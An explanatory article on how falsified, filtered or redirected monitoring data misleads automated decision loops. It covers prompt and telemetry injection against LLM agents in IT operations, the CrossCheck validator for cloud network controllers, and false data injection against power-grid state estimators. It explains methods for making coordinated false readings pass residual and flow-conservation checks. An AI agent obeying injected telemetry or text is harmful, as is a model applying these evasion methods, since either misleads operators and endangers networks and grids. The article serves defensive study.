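# Manipulation of monitoring data in automated AI decision loops

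## How monitoring data reaches an automated decision

Monitoring data, or telemetry, is data that an organisation collects continuously about a system or its surroundings. Examples include server logs, electricity meter readings, the positions that ships broadcast by radio and user ratings of a chatbot's answers. People still read much of this data, but programs also act on it directly. For example, a network controller moves traffic away from links that look full, and an AI system reads error messages and rolls back a software release.

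Such programs receive no information about the world except the data. Someone who can write, filter or reroute the data can therefore steer the decision without touching the program. Designers have often assumed that the data is accurate. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues found in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* that earlier research on AI agents for IT operations had assumed faithful telemetry.

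### The decision loop

An automated system of this kind runs a decision loop, in which it repeatedly measures the world, estimates the world's state from the measurements, and acts on the estimate. The state *x* is the true condition of the world, which the system cannot read directly. The observation *y* depends on the state, with some error *e*. In the simplest case *y* = *h*(*x*) + *e*, where *h* describes how an instrument turns a condition into a reading. The system computes a state estimate from the observations so far, *x̂* = *f*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₜ), and uses it to choose an action, *a* = *g*(*x̂*). The action changes the state, which affects the next observation.

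A thermostat is one of the simplest examples. The state is the temperature of the room, the observation is the thermometer's reading, the estimate might be the average of the last five readings, and the action is to switch the heating on or off. If someone puts a lamp next to the thermometer, the heating stays off in a cold room, even though every part of the thermostat works as intended.

The true state *x* appears nowhere in *f* or *g*, so the thermostat can compare its estimate only with more readings, not with the room itself. Many systems make this comparison by computing the residual, the gap between the measurements received and those the estimate predicts, and they raise an alarm when it grows large. A small residual means only that the readings agree with one another. A second thermometer would reveal the lamp's effect if it were across the room, but on the same shelf it would confirm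 the wrong value. Feedback after an action has the same limit, because evidence that a repair worked also arrives as monitoring data, often by the same route.

### Logs, metrics and traces

Suppose a customer of an online shop presses "pay", waits eight seconds and gets an error because the payment database is overloaded. The overload is the hidden state. The shop's software can record the failure in three ways. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for monitoring data, gives standard definitions of all three.

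A log is a timestamped message about an event, such as "14:02:07 payment failed, order 4415, database timeout". A metric is a number that summarizes events over a period, such as a 4 percent failure rate for payment requests between 14:02 and 14:03. A trace records the path of a single request through the shop's services and the time it spent in each, such as 20 milliseconds in the gateway, 180 in the payment service and 7,800 in the database.

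Outsiders can influence logs, metrics and traces in different ways. Logs and traces contain text, some of which comes from the visitor. The fields that OpenTelemetry lists for a web request include the address requested, the search terms in it and the browser's description of itself. The visitor's machine sets all of these, which makes them untrusted fields. Metrics mostly hold numbers, but a visitor can change them by causing the events they count. A thousand requests for pages that do not exist will raise the error rate, and the resulting figure is accurate. In traces, the identifier that links the steps can also arrive with the request. W3C's *Trace Context* warns that if a public service carelessly continues any trace it receives, an attacker can forge colliding identifiers and make the monitoring data unusable.

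### From the event to the action

The record of the failed payment starts in the shop's own software, which logs only the events its developers chose to record. Anyone who controls the machine can write anything to the log or turn logging off. Anyone who can reach a physical sensor, or send it a signal it accepts as genuine (spoofing), can likewise falsify or stop its readings.

Next, the program pushes the record to a monitoring server, or the server fetches it from a list of targets. Prometheus, a widely used open-source metrics tool, supports both methods. According to Prometheus' *Security model*, untrusted users may run some of the targets, and the default settings should stop one target from posing as another. One option removes that protection, and administrators usually enable it for the Pushgateway, the component that accepts pushed metrics. Anyone who can reach the Pushgateway can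 then create any series of readings they like. If an administrator fills the list of targets from a directory of running services, people who can edit that directory may also gain some control over where the readings come from.

The record then crosses a network. Okmianski (2009), in *Transmission of Syslog Messages over UDP*, specified a lightweight way to do this, in which each log message travels as one packet without acknowledgement, and described the risks. The receiver cannot establish which machine sent a message, so an attacker could stop a critical process and then forge a notice that it had restarted. An attacker could also record a machine's normal messages, take the machine off the network and replay them with new time stamps, and the administrators would see nothing unusual. Packets can also be lost without notice, so someone on the path can discard messages they want to hide.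 Okmianski allowed this transport only on specially managed networks and recommended an encrypted connection everywhere else. Encryption helps against people on the path but not against a false message written by the sending machine itself.

Most large systems pass records through an intermediate program that cleans, combines and forwards them before they reach storage. OpenTelemetry's *Architecture* describes a design in which receivers take data in, processors work on it and exporters send copies to one or more destinations. Depending on the configuration file, a processor can change a record, drop it or generate a new one. The same incoming data can also run through two sets of processors, so the security team and the operations team may end up with different versions of one event. Much of the dropping is routine, because operators often keep only a sample of traces to save money. With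 a common method that OpenTelemetry calls head sampling, the system decides whether to keep a trace before anyone can know how the request will end. A shop that keeps 10 percent of its traces this way will have no trace for about nine in ten of its failed payments.

Once monitoring data is stored, people with access to the storage can edit or delete past records. Prometheus has an interface for deleting stored time series, which its developers now disable by default. A query then selects from the remaining data by time window, service, or severity, so the person who writes it decides what to leave out of the next stage. Alerts are standing queries with a threshold, and they often start the diagnosis. Anyone with access to the alert manager that accompanies Prometheus can create an alert, mark one as resolved, or silence it.

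At the end of the path, a program turns the query's results into an estimate ("the payment database is overloaded") and the estimate into an action ("add capacity"). The program may be a fixed rule, a statistical model or, increasingly, a language model.

### Agents and prompt injection

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. An agent is an LLM with tools for reading data and taking actions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as running a loop of perception, reasoning and action until it reaches its goal. This is the same decision loop, with an LLM doing the reasoning.

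In IT operations, as Pasquini and colleagues describe it, an alert activates the agent, which queries logs, metrics and traces over several rounds, forms a diagnosis, and submits a remediation, meaning the repair action it has chosen. A human engineer or another agent then carries out the repair. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), ranks such agents by how much authority they have. Those with the least can only retrieve and summarise information. At the next levels, agents suggest causes, then draft configuration changes, and at the highest level a controller keeps submitting changes and verifying the results. The survey found comparatively strong evidence for the assistants that only read and much thinner evidence for agents that change things.

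The model writes the agent's state estimate in prose, using whatever text the queries returned. This exposes the agent to prompt injection, which a thermostat does not face. In prompt injection, someone places text in material that a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a sentence in the CV that orders the model to approve it. The model may obey. David C attributes the problem to the design of the models, which enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, and expects that developers may never remove it completely.

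In telemetry injection, the corresponding attack on monitoring data, an outsider causes a system to record text or values they choose in its own telemetry. Older attacks on logs often depended on breaking the format, for instance by faking the start of a new entry. Pasquini and colleagues point out that telemetry injection does not need to break the format, so strict format checks do not stop it. The injected text does not have to be an instruction, because a plausible but false account of what went wrong can be enough to cause a wrong diagnosis.

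Official advice on this is still fairly general. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that agents consider how trustworthy each data source is and that operators deny agents write access to logs. The first recommendation is hard to enforce if David C is right, because the model weighs the sources inside the same prompt that holds the hostile text. David C puts more weight on limits outside the model, and cites with approval a rule that an LLM's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. Under that rule, an agent that reads web server logs would often have only the privileges of an anonymous visitor and could make very few repairs.

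### What an alarm is worth

How much a reading should change an estimate depends on how often the same reading would appear if nothing were wrong. Suppose a machine has a fault in 1 percent of periods, and its alarm sounds in 95 percent of the periods with a fault and 2 percent of those without one. Out of 10,000 periods, the alarm sounds in 95 of the 100 with a fault and 198 of the 9,900 without one. Of the 293 alarms, 95 are real, so a single alarm means a 32 percent chance of a fault.

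The same calculation is shorter in odds. Before any alarm, the odds of a fault are 1 to 99. An alarm is 47.5 times as likely during a fault as during a normal period (95 divided by 2), so it raises the odds to 47.5 to 99. A second alarm, if its errors are independent of the first one's, multiplies the odds by 47.5 again, to about 2,256 to 99, which is a 96 percent probability of a fault.

If both alarms come from one feed, the second sounds whenever the first does, whether or not there is a fault. The second alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a fault by one, leaving the probability at 32 percent. The same applies to two dashboards that draw on the same collector, or two sensors behind one compromised gateway.

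If outsiders can set off the alarm at will and make it sound in 20 percent of normal periods, the multiplier falls from 47.5 to 4.75, and one alarm then means a less than 5 percent chance of a fault. This can happen without anyone tampering with the machine, the alarm or the program that reads it. Silence can also become uninformative. A quiet period normally means about a 0.05 percent chance of a fault, but if someone blocks every alarm, silence is equally likely with or without a fault, and the chance returns to the original 1 percent.

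A system that still uses the old error rates, and counts every alarm as independent, will get several of these cases wrong:

| What the system receives | Actual chance of a fault | Chance the system computes |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 32% | 32% |
| Two independent alarms | 96% | 96% |
| Two alarms from one feed | 32% | 96% |
| One alarm, after outsiders raise the false alarm rate to 20% | 4.6% | 32% |
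| Silence | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Silence, while someone blocks every alarm | 1% | 0.05% |

Correcting the error rates does not fully repair the damage, because operators who learn that most alarms are now false will sensibly start to ignore them, even the real ones. Okmianski described a cruder attack, in which forged messages about trouble on one machine keep administrators busy while the attacker breaks into another.

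### Corrupting, curating and redirecting

Corrupting data means making it false, which in the model means that someone changes *y*. *Manipulation of View* (2020), an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE, describes how this happens in industrial systems. Operators or controllers receive false information about the state of a physical process and may respond with harmful commands. A replayed message is also corrupted data because its new time stamp is false, even though its content was once true.

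Curating data means choosing which true data gets through. Every *y* that arrives is genuine, but *f* works on a selection someone else made. MITRE's *Denial of View* covers the crudest case, in which an attacker keeps status messages from the operators so they miss a change. Curating does not always require access to the filter. Okmianski noted that a flood of trivial messages can force an overloaded receiver to discard serious ones.

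Redirecting means sending the system to a different source of data. The readings may be accurate and complete, but they describe some other state *x*′, as if a thermostat were wired to the flat next door. Someone can do this by editing the directory of services from which a monitoring server takes its targets.

Which checks work depends on the kind of manipulation. A digital signature on each message exposes a value that somebody altered on the way. It does not detect curated data, because every message that arrives is authentic, and it catches redirected data only if the receiver also checks that the signer is the right source for the question.

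All three words refer to deliberate acts, but each has an accidental equivalent. Hardware faults garble packets. Okmianski mentions machines that send logs under another machine's name because they are misconfigured. Data loss is even more common. Under the defaults described in OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency*, a collector that cannot reach its destination retries for up to five minutes and often holds about 1,000 batches of data, after which it starts to drop records.

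Engineers can usually handle accidental error if it is unrelated to the decision. They measure how often it happens, include that rate in the estimate, and average over many readings. A manipulator chooses the error for its effect on the decision, so past error rates are a poor guide to it, and averaging fails if the manipulator controls all the readings. Some accidental errors are also hard to correct with these methods. A collector's queue tends to overflow when a network or storage system is already in trouble, which is when operators most need the records, and a single software bug can put the same wrong value into every feed.

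## Wrong inputs without an attacker: a cloud provider's network controller

A software bug can give an automated system a false state estimate without any attacker. In *CrossCheck*, Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026) read the internal reports on every major outage in one large cloud provider's network between 2019 and 2024. In more than a third of the outages, the program that controls the network worked correctly but had received data that did not match the network's real state. This was the most common cause of the outages.

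The figure comes from one network, though engineers at other providers told the researchers informally that they have the same problem. An older study of more than 100 outages did not find that wrong inputs were the leading cause. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that operators have since adopted some of that study's advice, which may have made other causes rarer.

### How the controller chooses routes

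A cloud provider's data centres exchange traffic over a private wide-area network (WAN) of routers and long-distance links. In older designs, the routers worked out routes among themselves. Many large providers now use software-defined networking (SDN), in which a central program called the controller computes routes for the whole network and installs them on the routers. Because the controller plans all the traffic together, it can use expensive links more fully.

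The controller has two main inputs. One is the demand matrix *D*, a table in which *D*ᵢⱼ is the rate of traffic that enters at router *i* and leaves at router *j*. The other is the topology, a map of the working links and their capacities. A link is often a bundle of cables, so cutting one cable can reduce the link's capacity without removing the link from the map.

*Decentralized cloud wide-area network traffic engineering with BLASTSHIELD* (Krishnaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes how Microsoft's controllers use these inputs. The controllers first place the most important traffic on fast paths, with alternatives in case one fails. They then spread the remaining traffic so that the busiest link is as lightly loaded as possible. They repeat the calculation at least every three minutes. In the decision loop, the matrix and the map are the state estimate, and the routes are the action.

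In the network that Krentsel and colleagues studied, both inputs pass through dozens of services with millions of lines of code, which engineers update frequently. Programs on the servers measure demand. Other services assemble the map from the routers' link reports, a model of the network, and a record of which routers are under maintenance.

### Where the wrong inputs came from

Some errors started on the servers. In one outage, a new version of the measuring software left out part of the demand when adding it up. The controller planned routes for the smaller amount, and the real traffic caused severe congestion. In another, the software measured demand correctly, but a separate fault on the servers held some of the traffic back, so the controller planned for traffic that never entered the network.

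Other errors started in the routers. A bug in one router operating system caused it to send some status messages twice, and one of the two copies gave the number of packets received as zero. The control software classified the affected connections as faulty and stopped using them.

The services between the routers and the controller also corrupted correct data. An earlier paper, *The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), describes a router that correctly reported itself as drained, meaning the network should send it no traffic. The mapping service partly ignored the report and counted the router's links as available, which caused severe congestion.

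### The outage with a third of the network missing

The outage that Krentsel and colleagues describe in most detail began with a software update. In each region of the network, a program collects information about links from the routers and combines it into a simplified regional map. Another program joins the regional maps into a global one and passes it to the controller.

Engineers had installed the update in only some regions. It contained a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on the order in which events happen. When the bug was triggered, the regional programs built their maps before all the routers had responded. As a result, the global map was missing about a third of the network's capacity.

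The controller chose the best possible routes over the links that remained on the map, but those links could not carry all the demand. This caused throttling and congestion, although the links missing from the map were working.

This was an accidental case of curated data, because only some of the routers' true answers reached the map. A similar failure can have worse effects than slow traffic. *A Decentralized SDN Architecture for the WAN* (Krentsel, Saran and colleagues, 2024) describes an outage in which a partial map led to the loss of more than half of all packets for several minutes. More thorough testing of the controller would not have prevented either outage, because such tests check only whether the routes are right for a given map.

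### Why the sanity checks passed the map

The controller checked its inputs and would have rejected a map that was empty or had an empty region. This map had some capacity in every region, so it passed. In another outage, a check rejected any map in which a metropolitan area was missing all its routers. The faulty map was missing a large share of the routers in many areas, but every area still had some, so it passed too.

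A stricter limit would cause a different problem. If the operators had rejected any map that showed a sudden loss of more than 20 percent of capacity, the race condition would not have caused an outage. But after an earthquake that destroyed a quarter of the network, the same rule would reject the correct map, and the controller would keep sending traffic towards dead links. Krentsel and colleagues found that operators do use such rules, based on past values and past outages. The rules accumulate over the years, need constant revision, and sometimes reject unusual inputs that are correct.

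These checks are static, meaning they compare an input with fixed limits or with its own history. A map that lacks a third of the network could be accurate on a very bad day, so checking it requires other evidence about the current state of the network.

Checks can also fail because they test items one at a time. In July 2026, an automated system at Microsoft's cloud service Azure wrongly expanded a repair from one optical device to all those on the routes out of a data centre. A safety check was supposed to confirm that at least one of two redundant paths would stay available. According to Microsoft's review, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), the check examined each device separately and approved the work. The resulting disruption lasted about five hours.

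Microsoft limited the damage a faulty controller can do by dividing its network into slices, each with its own controller. It did this after an earlier global outage, in which one bug removed the controller's routes and another delayed their return by treating the recovering routers as if they were under maintenance. Krishnaswamy and colleagues found that this reduced traffic loss from controller failures by 60 percent. Slicing protects less against false data from a shared source, because every slice controller still plans from a map and a demand matrix for the whole network.

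### Flow conservation as a check

Krentsel and colleagues built CrossCheck, a system that compares the controller's inputs with measurements taken directly from the routers. It relies on flow conservation, the principle that traffic entering a link or router must leave it, except for the few packets that are lost. Each packet adds to several counters along its path, so these counters should agree.

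CrossCheck collects three kinds of data from each router. Every ten seconds, it reads counters of the bytes sent and received on each link. It records whether each end of a link reports the link as working. It also reads the forwarding tables, which determine where each router sends traffic. With these tables, CrossCheck can trace the path of every entry in the demand matrix and calculate the load the matrix implies for each link.

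In a healthy network, four conditions should hold. Krentsel and colleagues measured how closely the provider's network met them over two weeks:

| Condition | How closely it held |
|---|---|
| Both ends of a link report the same status | 99.98% of the time |
| Traffic sent into a link equals traffic received at the other end | Within 4% on 95% of links |
| Traffic entering a router equals traffic leaving it | Within 0.21% at 95% of routers |
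| Load implied by the demand matrix equals load on the counters | Within 5.6% on 75% of links |

The small gaps are normal because some packets are still in transit when a router reads its counters, clocks differ slightly, and routes can change during the measurement. The last condition is the loosest, since it depends on the routes as well as the counters.

### A three-router example

Suppose routers A, B and C are connected in a line, each with its own data centre, and traffic flows only from A towards C. A sends 23 units to B and 52 to C, and B sends 30 to C. The link from A to B therefore carries 75 units (23 + 52), and the link from B to C carries 82 (52 + 30).

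Now suppose that B's counter for traffic arriving from A breaks and reads 0. The two ends of that link disagree, and B appears to send out 105 units while taking in only 30. Everything else in the network still matches. There are also four other ways to estimate the load on the link, and all of them give 75:

- A's own counter shows 75 units sent.
- The demand matrix implies 75.
- A takes in 75 units from its data centre and has nowhere else to send them.
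- B sends out 105 units and receives 30 from its data centre, so the other 75 must come from A.

CrossCheck can therefore replace the faulty reading with 75.

A false demand matrix produces a different pattern. Suppose all the counters work, but the matrix omits the 52 units that A sends to C:

| Measuring point | Counters | Load implied by the false matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Into A from its data centre | 75 | 23 |
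| Link from A to B | 75 at both ends | 23 |
| Into B from its data centre | 30 | 30 |
| Out of B to its data centre | 23 | 23 |
| Link from B to C | 82 at both ends | 30 |
| Out of C to its data centre | 82 | 30 |

The matrix is now 52 units short at every point on the path from A to C, while the counters are all consistent with one another. A broken counter causes mismatches around one link, whereas a wrong matrix entry causes them along a whole path, so CrossCheck uses the location of the mismatches to decide which input is wrong.

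### Repair and validation

A real network can have many faulty counters at once, so CrossCheck corrects the counter readings before it checks the controller's inputs. For each link between two routers, it makes the same five estimates as in the example: one from the counter at each end, one from the demand matrix, and one from the flow balance at each router.

The flow balances depend on neighbouring links, whose counters may also be wrong. CrossCheck therefore repeats the balance calculation 20 times, each time picking at random which available reading to use for each neighbour. The most frequent result becomes that router's estimate, and its weight is the share of rounds that produced it. The other three estimates each have a weight of one. CrossCheck then groups estimates that lie within 5 percent of each other and chooses the group with the largest total weight.

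It first settles only the link with the clearest result. It then recalculates all the others with that value fixed, settles the next clearest, and continues until every link has a value. This lets it use good readings to correct bad ones several links away. Krentsel and colleagues proved that the method will repair any error in the counters of a single link if the demand matrix and routes are correct and the other counters have only ordinary noise.

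CrossCheck gives the demand matrix a vote, even though it is about to test that matrix, to keep broken counters from making a correct matrix look wrong. In a simulated network with 30 percent of its counters faulty, CrossCheck raised false alarms more than 90 percent of the time without repair. Adding the matrix's vote reduced false alarms more than any other part of the method.

To validate the matrix, CrossCheck compares the load the matrix implies for each link with the repaired value. It counts the two as matching if they differ by no more than about 5.6 percent, and it raises an alert unless more than 71.4 percent of links match. Both limits came from a two-week trial when the network was known to be healthy. In the three-router example, only two of the six measuring points (33 percent) match.

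CrossCheck validates the map by taking a majority vote among five signals for each link. Two give the physical status at each end, two show whether each router is receiving regular test messages from the other, and the fifth shows whether the repaired load is above zero. In the race-condition outage, these signals would have shown that the missing links were up. When Krentsel and colleagues applied the method to the provider's outage records, it detected every incorrect map.

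The majority vote can miss a failure that leaves most status signals normal. During the Azure outage, the physical links and the connections between neighbouring routers still appeared healthy after the routes had gone. If four status signals show that a link is up and only the lack of traffic suggests otherwise, the vote treats the link as working.

Larger networks make the test of the demand matrix more reliable. Suppose that each of *n* links matches with probability *p* when the matrix is correct, independently of the others, and that the cutoff Γ is below *p*. The false positive rate is then at most e^(−*nK*), where

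*K* = Γ ln(Γ/*p*) + (1 − Γ) ln((1 − Γ)/(1 − *p*)).

If *p* is 75 percent and the cutoff is 60 percent, *K* is about 0.054. The false positive rate is then at most 0.45 percent with 100 links and 0.002 percent with 200. A similar formula bounds the chance of missing a wrong matrix. Both bounds assume that links match or fail independently, but a shared bug could make that untrue.

### What the tests measured

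Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck for four weeks in shadow mode, in which it read live data from the provider's network but could not affect the controller. It raised no false alarms, which shows that it could cope with the ordinary noise of a working network, but four weeks is a short time to measure rare events. If CrossCheck raised one false alarm every two weeks on average, there would still be about a 14 percent chance of seeing none in four weeks.

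During the trial, CrossCheck also caught the only wrong input known to have occurred. A new software release had counted demand twice, which doubled every entry in one copy of the demand database. The existing static checks missed the error, and staff took most of three days to notice it. The live controller used a different copy, so no outage followed, but some capacity planning systems used the faulty data. Detecting one very large error is weak evidence of how well CrossCheck would detect a small one.

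The researchers simulated errors by removing some of the demand from real data on the provider's network, which has roughly 100 routers and 1,000 links. CrossCheck detected 74 percent of the errors that removed 2 to 3 percent of total demand, and all of those that removed 5 percent or more. It did only slightly worse when the errors raised some entries and lowered others, which leaves the total about the same. Detection was weaker in a small research network with 12 routers, where increases and decreases more often cancelled out on the same links.

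Another set of simulations kept the demand matrix correct but corrupted the counter readings. CrossCheck raised no false alarms until more than 30 percent of the counters, chosen at random, had been set to zero. When the errors affected whole routers at once, or changed readings by a random factor, the limit was about 25 percent. CrossCheck was much more sensitive to missing forwarding tables, and false alarms began when more than 4 percent of routers failed to report theirs.

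The 30 percent figure measures how well CrossCheck avoids flagging a correct matrix when counters are broken. It does not mean that CrossCheck can detect deliberate falsification of 30 percent of the counters. The researchers also tested damaged counters together with a wrong matrix, and CrossCheck detected every case. But that damage was random, which creates more mismatches and makes an alert more likely.

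### Independent bugs and coordinated falsification

CrossCheck works because separate bugs rarely produce errors that agree. Link status, byte counters and forwarding tables come from different parts of a router. In five years of major outages, Krentsel and colleagues found no case of two of the three failing at once. Operators also reduce the risk of shared bugs by buying routers from several manufacturers and installing new software in stages, according to the 2024 paper.

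An attacker can make false readings consistent with each other. In the three-router example, an attacker who wanted to hide the missing 52 units would have to lower six readings by 52: the one where traffic enters A, the two on each link, and the one where traffic leaves C. Every link and router would then balance, and the counters would match the false matrix, so CrossCheck would approve it. Attackers can falsify power-grid meter readings in the same way, so that the readings still satisfy the physical equations.

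In a large network this would mean changing many counters on many routers. But all of CrossCheck's readings in the provider's network travel through the same type of interface and end up in one database. Keeping this path simple and separate from the controller's own software reduces the risk of shared bugs, but it would not stop someone with write access to the database from changing all the readings there.

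Some false matrices are consistent with correct counter readings. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, A sends 100 units to D and B sends 100 to E through a shared router. If the matrix instead lists traffic from A to E and from B to D, the load on every link is the same. The error might become visible only after the controller has used the false matrix to move traffic.

CrossCheck's tolerances can also let errors through. It counts how many links match but ignores how far off the others are, so a large error can pass if it affects only a few links. A bug is unlikely to stay within these limits for long, but someone who knows them could do so deliberately.

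Security researchers found a similar problem much earlier in WATCHERS, a method that used flow conservation to find routers that were discarding packets. *Using Conservation of Flow as a Security Mechanism in Network Protocols* (Hughes, Aura and Bishop, 2000) showed that an attacker could defeat WATCHERS because it did not sufficiently verify the assumptions behind the check.

An attacker might also want CrossCheck to raise an alarm. In 2024, Krentsel and colleagues suggested that operators could respond to a failed check by calling an engineer or by temporarily returning to the last accepted input. If that return were automatic, someone who could corrupt enough counters could keep the controller on an old map. Old data can do harm even without an attacker. In an incident that Krentsel, Saran and colleagues describe, part of a network lost contact with its controllers and kept its existing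 routes. Those routes did not use the links that engineers were returning to service, and severe congestion lasted until staff found and fixed the fault.

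## False meter readings in power grids

Power-grid operators were checking their measurements against physical laws long before CrossCheck did something similar for a data network. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed that someone who knows the grid's equations can evade this check by altering several meter readings together so that they still fit the equations. The operators then misjudge the state of the grid, and no alarm sounds. Engineers call this false data injection.

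### How operators estimate the state of a grid

A transmission grid consists of power lines that meet at nodes called buses. The voltage at every bus rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, but the waves at different buses are slightly out of step. This difference in timing, the phase angle, largely determines how much power a line carries. Operators can calculate the flow on every line from the voltage and phase angle at every bus, so these voltages and angles are the state *x*.

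Conventional meters do not measure phase angles. They measure the power on lines, the power that enters or leaves at buses, and the size of the voltage. A program in the control centre, the state estimator, then looks for the state that best fits the readings. In a simplified version, the DC model, the voltages are fixed and the readings depend on the angles in a linear way:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of readings, *x* the list of unknown angles and *e* the measurement error. *H* is a table of numbers that depends on how the lines connect the buses and how easily each line carries power. The readings normally outnumber the unknowns, so the readings can be compared with one another.

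The estimator chooses the state that makes the squared differences between the actual and predicted readings as small as possible in total. If all meters are equally accurate, the result is

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*z*.

The residual is *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*. To find bad data with the chi-square test, operators square the residuals, scale each by the normal error of its meter, and add them up. An alarm sounds if the total exceeds what ordinary noise would produce in, say, 95 or 99 percent of cases. A second test checks for a single unusually large residual.

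Several other programs depend on the estimate. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, name contingency analysis, which calculates whether the grid would survive the loss of a line or generator, and the programs that look for the cheapest safe way to run the power stations. These calculations run automatically, but operators usually decide how to act on the results. A diagram in Kundur's *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid* shows their choices: preventive action if the grid is working but could not withstand a fault, emergency control if it is already in trouble, and restorative control after an outage.

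### A grid with three meters

Suppose three buses, A, B and C, form a triangle with a meter on each line. Only differences between angles matter, so the angle at C can be set to zero. That leaves two unknowns, the angle *x*₁ at A and the angle *x*₂ at B. In suitable units, the flow on each line equals the difference between the angles at its ends:

| Meter | Row of *H* | Predicted reading |
|---|---|---|
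| Line from A to C | (1, 0) | *x*₁ |
| Line from B to C | (0, 1) | *x*₂ |
| Line from A to B | (1, −1) | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |

If the true angles are 0.3 and 0.1 and the meters have no noise, the readings are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The first reading always equals the sum of the other two when the readings are correct, and the residual test for this grid checks only that.

| What the attacker does | Readings | Estimated angles | Residuals |
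|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Raises the first reading by 0.1 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.367, 0.133 | 0.033, −0.033, −0.033 |
| Raises the first and third readings by 0.1 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 |

When the attacker changes only the first reading, the estimator spreads the mismatch of 0.1 equally over the three meters, so the operators can tell that something is wrong but not which meter is at fault. When the attacker changes the first and third readings together, the mismatch disappears, although the estimated angle at A is wrong by 0.1.

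If the line from A to B can safely carry 0.25, the operators will now see a false overload and may shift generation to relieve it. An attacker could also hide a real overload by lowering the same two readings.

### Why the residual does not change

Liu, Ning and Reiter's result covers any grid that follows the linear model. The attacker chooses an error *c* for the estimate and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The new estimate is

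(*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Hc* = *x̂* + *c*,

and the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

which is the same as before. In the triangle, *c* = (0.1, 0) gives *Hc* = (0.1, 0, 0.1), the change in the last row of the table. The result also holds if the estimator gives some meters more weight than others.

A stricter alarm threshold would not help, because the attack leaves the residual unchanged. The altered readings match what untampered meters would have sent if the grid had been in the state *x* + *c*. The attacker chooses errors that are consistent with one another, unlike the separate software bugs that CrossCheck catches.

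### What the attacker must know and control

To calculate *Hc*, an attacker needs to know how the lines connect, their electrical properties and where the meters are. The attacker must also control every meter whose reading has to change. In the triangle, shifting the angle at A means changing the readings of both meters on the lines that end there. Real grids usually also measure the power entering at A and at its neighbours, so the attacker has to change those readings too. The number of meters needed to shift the angle at one bus depends on how many lines meet there, and hardly at all on the size of the grid. An attacker who intercepts the readings between the substations and the control centre, as Liu, Wu and Liu assume, could change them all in one place.

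Partial knowledge of a grid can be worse for an attacker than none. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) simulated attackers who knew different amounts about a standard 14-bus test grid. A crude change to one line left a clear residual. Attackers with partial knowledge left an even larger residual because they changed many readings in ways that were not quite consistent. The residual fell to the level of ordinary noise only when the attacker had full knowledge. A detector that used the residuals caught 99 percent of the crude attacks but only 7 percent of the full-knowledge attacks, about the same as its false positive rate of 6 percent.

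Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* that some changes in a grid's state barely affect the meter readings, for instance where meters are sparse. In such cases, an attacker can cause a serious error in the estimate of the grid's state by changing the readings by no more than meter noise.

### The nonlinear model

Control centres generally use the more accurate AC model, *z* = *h*(*x*) + *e*, in which power flows depend on the voltages and on the sines and cosines of the angles. The estimator solves this model iteratively, and false data of the form *a* = *Hc* no longer fits it exactly.

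Suppose each flow in the triangle is the sine of the angle difference. If the attacker still adds 0.1 to the first and third readings, a residual of about 0.001 remains on each meter. These residuals are about thirty times smaller than those left by the crude change to one meter, and real meter noise could easily hide them. They grow with the size of the shift.

An attacker can close the gap by adding *a* = *h*(*x* + *c*) − *h*(*x*). For the triangle, this means adding 0.094 to the first reading and 0.097 to the third. These numbers depend on the current state of the grid, so the attacker must know *x* as well as the equations and recalculate as conditions change. In the linear model, the same false data works at any time.

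Hoque and colleagues tested this version on the 14-bus grid, with 72 measurements and 27 unknowns. They shifted one angle by 4 degrees. The chi-square total averaged 43.6 both with and without the attack, and no alarm sounded. A test on a 118-bus grid gave the same result. Attacks calculated from the linear model usually failed against the AC estimator unless the attacker knew at least half of the grid's layout.

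### Attacks learned from past readings

Grid operators keep details of their networks confidential, but past readings contain much of the same information. In the triangle, someone who knew nothing about power lines but had a few hundred sets of readings would soon notice that the first reading in each set always equals the sum of the other two.

Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, applied this idea to the AC model. They used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs it. The network included the general form of the power equations but not the properties of any line. After training it on up to 1,440 simulated sets of readings, they shifted the compressed numbers and added the resulting change in the network's output to genuine readings.

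The researchers tested the method on simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses. With a medium-sized shift, 95.1 percent of the altered sets passed the chi-square test, which had been set to pass 95 percent of genuine ones. A shift three times as large lowered the figure to 92.4 percent. A machine-learning detector that also looked for unusual residuals did no better, passing between 94.6 and 98.4 percent of the attacks. The method became less reliable when it had fewer past readings to learn from, and its success dropped sharply once the attacker controlled too few meters.

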